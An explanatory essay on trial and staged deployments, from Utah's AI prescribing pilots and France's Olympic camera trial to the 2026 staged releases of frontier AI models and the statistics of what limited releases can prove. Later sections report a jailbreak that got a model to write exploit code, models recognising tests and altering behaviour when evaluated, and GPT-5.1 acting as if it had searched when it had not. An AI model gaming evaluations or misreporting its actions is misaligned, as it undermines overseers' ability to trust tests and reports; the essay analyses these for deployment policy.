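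The 97% is too high, because only the disagreements got a second opinion. A second physician might have rejected some of the 655 renewals that the first one approved, but those weren't reviewed again, so the second review could only raise the score. For its newer pilots, in which an AI starts treatment, the state requires at least 95% agreement before physicians stop approving each prescription in advance. A score of 91% would fail that test, while 97% would pass. Doctronic's agreement has its own benchmarks, but the people running any trial with a pass mark have to decide beforehand how to calculate the score.

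The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the medical board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until someone independently validated the evidence. Agreement is also a limited measure, because a physician and an AI that rely on the same incomplete record can agree and both be wrong.

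The pilot's terms became stricter while it ran. At first, Doctronic could apply to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, so that easy blood-pressure renewals cannot count toward the requirement for a riskier drug. The state also removed two drugs, including the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, which had worried members of the medical and pharmacy boards. The board now has a working group that sees new proposals before the state approves them.

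Critics prompted much of this. One change concerned who would pay for a mistake. The office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was more. In the May memorandum, it proposed removing the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Its current rules prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them to insure against it or cover the cost themselves. Every prescription also goes out under a named physician's licence. But patients had already been using the system for about four months when the office proposed these corrections.

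About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. The gate had held, unlike in the Durham trial. But this also meant that more than half of the 12-month pilot had passed without the state observing an AI renew prescriptions on its own, which was what it had set aside its rules to try. Doctronic's term ran to October 2026, and the office treats any extension as a new decision.

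### Prescribing acne cream

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions. Patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photos of their faces. The AI then chooses from a short list of creams and gels for mild or moderate acne. It cannot prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

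According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. (Accounts differ on whether the 500 include the first 100.) After that, a physician checks a sample each week. The state's own description instead requires two physicians to approve each early prescription, and makes the later reviews weekly and then monthly, with at least a tenth of prescriptions in the monthly sample.

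Those are proper gates, because passing them depends on results as well as the number of cases. A company needs 95% agreement with physicians and "zero missed hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should make the AI refuse. Under a stopping rule, a severe adverse event or critical failure must be reported within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving everything.

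The phrase "hundreds of cases" matters because 100 patients are too few to test the hard stops. If one patient in ten has a condition that should trigger a hard stop, the first 100 patients would include about ten such people. A system that missed one hard stop in ten would still have a 35% chance of handling all ten correctly. With 500 patients, about 50 would have such a condition, and the chance of handling them all correctly would fall to roughly 0.5%.

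Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. Nolla says clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. Utah had allowed renewals before new prescriptions, and acne creams before anything stronger. The state says it is less willing to test AI where mistakes would be worse and harder to undo. The German judges in the Kalkar reactor case reasoned similarly about accidents.

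Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether the FDA should have reviewed it first. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. A trial that depends on a federal agency choosing not to act is less legally secure than its state agreement suggests.

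Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who studies health policy, warns of scope creep after a successful pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports her concern that once a system has won acceptance, its maker may change it substantially with much less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add diabetes drugs and other injectables, and Fadul would like to treat patients from the age of 13.

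Politicians have proposed larger sandboxes. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers get waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Utah allows three years at most. The following month the British government consulted on an "AI Growth Lab", which would relax particular rules for supervised tests in areas such as health care and transport. It said that some safeguards, including consumer protection and workers' rights, would stay in force. A ten-year waiver is hard to defend as a trial, because capable models change so much in one year that the product in use at the end would have little in common with the one the regulator let in.

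### France writes a trial into law

Since 2003 the French constitution has allowed laws to contain experimental provisions "for a limited purpose and duration". A trial in one region or at a few events usually treats people unequally. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, allows this if parliament precisely defines the experiment's purpose and conditions.

For the 2024 Paris Olympics, France passed a temporary law in May 2023 that let the police, transport operators and certain others run software on footage from cameras and drones at large sporting, cultural and festive events. The software looked for eight things, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, surging crowds and people going the wrong way. It could alert a human operator but could not identify anyone by their face or decide anything about them. The law set an end date of 31 March 2025 and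 required the government to give parliament an evaluation by the end of 2024.

The Constitutional Council upheld this in the same month. It relied on the ban on facial recognition, on human control of the software, and on the requirement for a prefect, the state's local representative, to authorise each use. It added the condition that the prefect must end an authorisation immediately once the reasons for it no longer apply. This framework was much firmer than the one in South Wales.

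An evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, reported in January 2025 that the software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas or going the wrong way, but much worse at detecting fires and people who had fallen over. The national railway, SNCF, received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 were relevant. The remaining 80 or so were presumably real but harmless objects.

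By then Laurent Nuñez, the head of the Paris police, had already told members of parliament, in September 2024, that the results were positive and that he favoured continuing. Parliament then voted to extend the trial into 2027 by adding a clause to a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck the clause out in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill, and did not rule on whether extending the trial was justified. In June the Senate voted to revive the trial until the end of 2027 in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The trial was supposed to last less than two years, but on that timetable it would end more than four and a half years after it became law.

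### Do temporary measures become permanent?

Opponents of the cameras had predicted this from the start, and they had a good precedent. In 2015 France let its intelligence services run algorithms on communications data to detect terrorist threats, as an experiment until the end of 2018. The first algorithm went into use only in late 2017, which gave some reason to extend the experiment. Parliament extended it to 2020 and then to 2021, and made it permanent in July 2021.

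One explanation is that politicians face very different consequences for the two kinds of mistake. If they end a surveillance programme and an attack follows, people will ask why they ended it. If they keep a useless one, the harm is spread across millions of people, few of whom will notice. By the time they decide, the organisation running the trial has also trained staff and signed contracts, and it often supplies most of the information about the results.

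Even so, expiry dates have some effect. The legal basis for the French cameras lapsed on 31 March 2025, and supporters had to go back to parliament and win a vote in public. Durham's risk-scoring tool had no expiry date, and the force kept using it long after the trial had stopped producing evidence. An expiry date also puts the burden on those who want to continue a measure, so the people exposed to it do not have to campaign for its end.

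The expiry date in the French law could force parliament to decide again, but parliament could do so without considering the evidence. The law required an evaluation but didn't specify what result would justify an extension, so people could keep their earlier views when the findings were mixed. In 2023, parliament could have set a limit, such as dropping any type of alert that was false more than half the time. SNCF would then have had to stop using the software to detect abandoned objects, but could have kept using it to detect people in forbidden areas. A later parliament could have repealed the limit, but it would have had to do so openly, after the committee had published its figures.

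## How are frontier AI models released in stages today?

The first well-known staged release of an AI model began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user typed in. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. As with France's camera trial, nobody fixed in advance what result would end the staged release.

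OpenAI then published four versions over nine months, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Because anyone could download each version, OpenAI could not recall a model after releasing it, though it could still withhold the larger ones.

OpenAI wanted to learn how convincing the text was, whether people were misusing the smaller versions and whether software could detect machine-written text. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the text's credibility out of ten. The second version scored 6.07, the third 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI reported that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish. Its detector caught about 95% of the full version's text. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that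 extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

This release was close to a trial. OpenAI started with questions, released larger versions of the model in steps, much as a drug trial raises the dose, and used what it learned. But it never said in advance what credibility score or amount of misuse would make it withhold the full version. Withholding it had also become less useful by August, when two other researchers published their own full-size copy.

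### Four groups of users

Developers now usually give a frontier model to four groups in turn. Their own staff use it first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes software migrations that the new model helped the company's engineers complete before release. Outside testers come next, including government institutes and security firms that try to make the model misbehave. The developer may then admit vetted partners, who use the model for real work, before releasing it to the public.

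A developer may keep the third group small either to run a trial or to control access. A trial limits numbers while the developer finds out whether to expand access. Access control keeps a dangerous ability away from people who might misuse it, and it could continue indefinitely without the developer learning anything. Because both produce a short list of approved users, telling them apart requires knowing what evidence would have changed the developer's next step and whether anyone wrote that down beforehand.

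The main releases of 2026 went as follows:

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Everyone |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
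| 26 June | Mythos 5 | About 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | Everyone |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved applicants |

### A head start for defenders

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and for more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before other developers built equally capable models. The model's system card, the safety document that comes with a release, says Anthropic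 decided against making the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities.

Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned, and it published the first results early. The 22 May update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

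Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic concluded that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, and that the wait for fixes carried new risks.

That was worth learning, but Project Glasswing was access control with the added aim of giving defenders a head start, not a trial of whether to release the model to the public. Anthropic had said that general release of such models depended on safeguards that could detect and block dangerous requests. The partners could hardly test those safeguards, because they were using the model for work that the safeguards would block. Anthropic sensibly planned to refine the safeguards on a less dangerous model instead.

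If the earlier stage had been a trial, its results might have delayed the next step. Anthropic could, for example, have withheld such models from the public until maintainers had fixed most of the flaws it had reported. Instead, it released Fable 5 to everyone 18 days after publishing the figure of 75 out of 530. But the company designed Fable 5 to refuse to exploit such flaws, so slow repairs mattered less if the safeguards held.

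### From 200 organisations to everyone

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It also said that Anthropic, and as far as it knew every other developer, had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Testers had already been attacking the safeguards for weeks. But Anthropic's stated condition was only that they be strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, and an outsider could not tell from that whether the safeguards had failed on 2 June or passed on 9 June.

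Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation) check for requests about hacking and most of biology and chemistry. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which lacks the restrictions on hacking.

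The main evidence for release came from people trying to defeat the classifiers. A jailbreak is a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. With a written gate, somebody would have had to decide whether partial progress by a capable tester counted as a failure.

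Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in recent testing, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in Windows.

The public launch also gave access to a much larger group. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and within three days of the launch Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The only gradual part of the public launch concerned computing capacity. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would pay for it separately until the company had enough computing capacity to include it in subscriptions again.

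Anthropic did prepare to learn from the public release. It required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and it promised not to train models on the data. South Wales Police, by contrast, had deleted unmatched faces and could no longer check for bias. But keeping records that could reveal a problem did not settle how big a problem would stop the release, and the US government soon had to decide that for itself.

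### Withdrawn after three days

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic under export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they needed ways to identify their users.

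The government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code demonstrating the same exploit.

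If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little, because an attacker could have used something else. The account comes from Anthropic, which lost sales because of the withdrawal, though it says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Mythos 5 had partly returned a few days earlier, when the government cleared it for a group of American organisations. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

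The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 controlled access by nationality and was not designed to find out anything about the model. Its effect resembled that of a clinical hold on a drug trial, except that the US Food and Drug Administration has to explain a hold in writing and publishes the possible grounds in advance. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) made what British judges would recognise as a complaint about legality. It said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

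Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, but nobody had settled which kind would justify a withdrawal. It has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could find out about it

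By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first. Such scores could become a stopping rule if a developer promised to suspend a model whenever a score rose above a certain level. So far, Anthropic has promised to begin "preliminary mitigations" at once for the most severe jailbreaks, which leaves it free to keep the model running.

### Twenty approved customers

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to begin with a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview opened on 26 June to around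 20 companies.

The request grew out of an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, which told federal agencies to build a framework for examining frontier models before release. *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* says the framework would require developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before a model went to trusted partners. The White House calls this access voluntary, and the order rules out any compulsory federal licence. The framework did not exist yet when GPT-5.6 was ready, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the limited preview as a temporary substitute.

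Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had told the government which partners were participating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an internal memo quoted by The Decoder that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". When the public launch was announced, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted".

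The official was probably right about the law. But two weeks before the preview began, the same government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. The arrangement was also bad for customers, because a company that wanted GPT-5.6 and did not get it had no published rule to consult or formal decision to challenge.

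OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, and the people who defend computer networks. It cooperated anyway because it thought doing so was the quickest way to a broad release.

The preview's stated questions make it look more like a trial than Project Glasswing does. OpenAI wanted to know whether its safeguards would restrain misuse and whether legitimate customers could still do their normal work. It had already used 700,000 hours of computing on automated attacks against those safeguards, and outside experts kept attacking them during the preview. OpenAI had also tested GPT-5.6 against the "critical" threshold in its own safety rules. In tests on two web browsers, the model found the components of an attack but did not assemble a working one by itself, so it stayed below that threshold.

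Yet OpenAI announced that it expected a broad release within weeks, and it named no rate of misuse or of wrongly blocked requests that would delay it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the wider launch followed further testing by CAISI and meetings between officials and the company, which kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after 13 days. Choosing the customers controlled who had access, but the evidence that seems to have mattered most came from government testers, who could have done the same work without any customers. A small group of approved companies was also unlikely to include many people intent on misuse.

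Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks, and introduced new safety practices before release. This is closer to a gate than anything in the GPT-5.6 preview, because OpenAI had described the critical level before the model existed and changed its plans when a model might have reached it. But OpenAI identified the possible risk through testing before release. The threshold determined whether release could begin, and did not specify what evidence OpenAI would need from a limited release before widening it.

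### One model in two versions

By autumn the split between Fable and Mythos had become Anthropic's normal way of releasing its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work.

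Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model, followed on 9 November. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes.

This is access control, and it works rather like the rules on prescription drugs. A pharmacist may give a strong painkiller only to patients with a prescription, and nobody treats their use of it as a trial for selling the drug in supermarkets. Similarly, a hospital's security team could use Mythos 5.2 for years without bringing the public any closer to getting it.

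When a danger depends on who the user is, vetting users may protect people better than a trial would. A request to find a flaw in a hospital's network is useful if it comes from the hospital and alarming if it comes from a stranger, and evidence about the average user doesn't change that. Vetting does much less about a danger that comes from the model itself. A model that tends to deceive the people it works for may deceive a vetted laboratory as readily as anyone else.

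### A pause on general release

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would stop putting new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse had improved. Anthropic also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Lotz (2026) led with this delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said no incident had prompted these steps. Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, did not count as a new model and stayed available.

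The pause is a real gate only if Anthropic has set how it will measure the filters and how good they must be. Otherwise the company can end the pause whenever it decides the filters are good enough, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

In a smaller experiment from the same announcement, Anthropic will wait 14 days before its own staff use each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other stage, and it usually begins before anyone outside the company has tested the model. The fixed wait leaves time to look for problems. To make it a gate, Anthropic would also have to say which findings would extend the wait.

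### What the written rules say about stages

Outside the United States, the most relevant document is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for developers to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Under the code, a signatory should put a model on the market only after judging its most serious risks acceptable, by criteria it wrote down in advance.

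The code also lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer might at first admit only vetted users or withhold the model's parameters, then gradually widen access based on what it observes in use. Widening access on that basis is much like a trial deployment, but it is optional. A signatory could release a model to everyone on the first day and still comply by relying on other safeguards.

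California's frontier AI law, which has applied since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so a very capable model trained with less computing power falls outside it. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

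California's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation. This makes it easier to use outside testers, because they can start before the report is ready. It also means that whether a preview counts as deployment depends on its purpose. Partners who use a model to repair their own software are doing more than evaluating it, so a release like Project Glasswing would probably count. A preview that the developer described as an evaluation might not, even if customers did much the same work.

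New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped that ban and made the law similar to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither state requires developers to show the results of one release stage before moving to the next.

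### Evaluators inside the company

The companies have been more willing to let outsiders watch them than to accept fixed conditions. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that developers give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

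Anthropic announced in October that it had given this kind of access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

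METR's work already reaches the public in other ways. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the system card for Mythos 5.2 includes METR's report on the model's capabilities. People inside the company can learn things that the report might miss, such as whether staff had doubts about a release or whether managers changed a test after seeing the results. An embedded evaluator could have told the public what happened to Fable's safeguards between June 2 and June 9.

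METR's staff can publish a warning about a model, but Anthropic can release the model anyway. They have less power than a drug trial's monitoring board, their closest counterpart in medicine. The board can also only make recommendations, but the drug company knows that a regulator will later ask how it responded to them. Bank examiners have more power as well, because they work for an authority that can fine a bank or close it.

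## What can a limited release show, and what can it miss?

Even evaluators with full access to a company can test a model only for problems somebody has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature. A frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

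Ordinary use also produces unexpected behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI had not been tracking that behaviour when it released the model.

Tests are also a poor guide to how often a problem occurs in real use, because testers deliberately choose difficult cases. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past, 21% of its answers in the harassment category were unsafe. In real use, the company found harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies.

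Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and real conversations, and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. Williams and colleagues found a clearer difference between tests and real conversations with another set of transcripts. GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made the tests recognizable.

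This matters only if models behave differently in the two settings, which *EvalDetectBench* did not measure. But AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says some models can alter their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

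A limited release helps with these problems. Users bring their own tasks, including ones no tester would have invented, and their conversations are real, so they look real. The developer also knows how many sessions took place, so it can estimate how often something goes wrong, though how much it can conclude depends on the number of sessions.

### What do 10,000 clean sessions prove?

Suppose a developer releases a model to a small group, monitors 10,000 sessions for a particular harm, and sees none. A rare harm could easily not appear in that many sessions, but the rule of three gives an upper limit on how common it could be.

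If each session has the same chance *p* of causing the harm, one session is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent sessions are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer wants the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean run. By convention, that is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

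In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom claimed their operations had no complications. The rule works well when *n* is above 30.

| Clean sessions | Highest plausible rate | Events at that rate in a billion sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
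| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. After 10,000 clean sessions, the true rate may be zero, but the developer cannot rule out 300,000 events in the next billion sessions. It would need about three million clean sessions to rule out a rate above one in a million.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days and involved around 20 companies. If each had run 500 sessions a day (an invented figure), the preview would have produced 130,000 sessions. Even if none had shown a particular harm, the preview would not have ruled out that harm occurring in one session in 43,000, or about 23,000 times in a billion sessions. That rate would be low enough for mildly bad answers, but too high for help with a biological weapon.

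The rule also holds only if the developer notices every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a monitor catches only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Williams and colleagues allowed for missed cases when they searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Under the rule of three, they could have ruled out any behaviour more common than one in 233,000. They claimed only one in 35,000, mainly because they assumed their search would reliably pick up a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times.

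Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model causes a harm either once in 100 tests or once in 200. Running 520 tests without seeing the harm shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A modest trial can therefore provide strong evidence about how often common harms occur, but almost no evidence about rare ones.

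Skilled attackers can produce evidence much faster than ordinary users. Kaur imagines a team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is safe increase ninefold. If an unsafe model failed on one ordinary prompt in 1,000 and a safe model half as often, it would take about 4,400 clean results to increase the odds as much. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer worried about misuse should hire good attackers before it admits customers, because a preview would produce this evidence more slowly.

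### What about harms that nobody has named?

The rule of three works for a harm that the developer is already looking for. A preview is most valuable for finding harms the developer isn't looking for, and statisticians have a different tool for those. It comes from problems like estimating how likely the next animal a naturalist meets is to be a new species. If she has seen many of the species on her list only once, there are probably many others she has not seen.

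*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to kinds of failure. Its method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure not seen before. The developer can check the limit after every session and stop when it is low enough, because the calculation allows for repeated checking. Monitoring boards in drug trials also check results repeatedly, so they need special stopping rules.

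In a test on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a weak assurance, since up to one session in ten could still have revealed a new kind of failure. Many of these failures were presumably minor, and broader categories would have required fewer sessions. But a short preview with a few thousand sessions clearly can't reveal every way a general-purpose model goes wrong.

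### Why are sessions not independent?

The calculations so far assume that sessions are independent. Suppose instead that 20 companies each run one automated task 500 times. The developer has 10,000 sessions, but if the outcome depends mostly on the task, it has learned about as much as it would from 20 independent ones. After 20 independent sessions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, compared with one in 3,333 after 10,000.

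Attackers violate the assumption of random sampling more seriously, because they try one method after another until something works, then repeat it and often share it. A safeguard might hold through every session of a preview because nobody knows how to defeat it, then fail thousands of times in the week after someone posts a method online. The preview's results would be accurate only for people who did not have the method.

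The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but is still relatively high. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, but a narrower one led to its withdrawal three days later.

### Who and what does a preview leave out?

Preview users are rarely a representative sample of later users. The companies that tried GPT-5.6 had government approval, and most of the organisations in Project Glasswing maintain important software, so few of their sessions would have involved a lonely teenager or a fraudster.

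A preview with many sessions may still include few from a particular group of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If 10,000 sessions pass without a failure but only 100 of them involve people under 18, the upper limit on the failure rate for that group is 3%. If none do, the preview has not tested the model with children.

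A 13-day preview can't reveal harms that take longer to appear. A person may come to depend on a chatbot over several months, and a team that lets a model write its software may discover a year later that nobody understands the code. In the Rennes drug trial, the danger took five days to appear. A developer doesn't know in advance how long to watch.

Other harms depend on scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model might give safe answers throughout a small test and reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests, which is another example of the rule of three. But some problems arise only because many people do the same thing at once, even when each of them does nothing wrong. An accurate report of a software flaw helps the person who maintains the program, but a volunteer may not be able to handle hundreds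 of them. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow its reports had this problem when only about 50 organisations had access to its model.

Finally, the product may change between the preview and the public launch. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a system can pass its tests and then get worse because someone updated the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in ChatGPT than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next one. Changes in what people asked and OpenAI's adjustments to the model's instructions may each explain part of this variation. A rate that a developer measures in June may be wrong by August, even if the model has kept its name.

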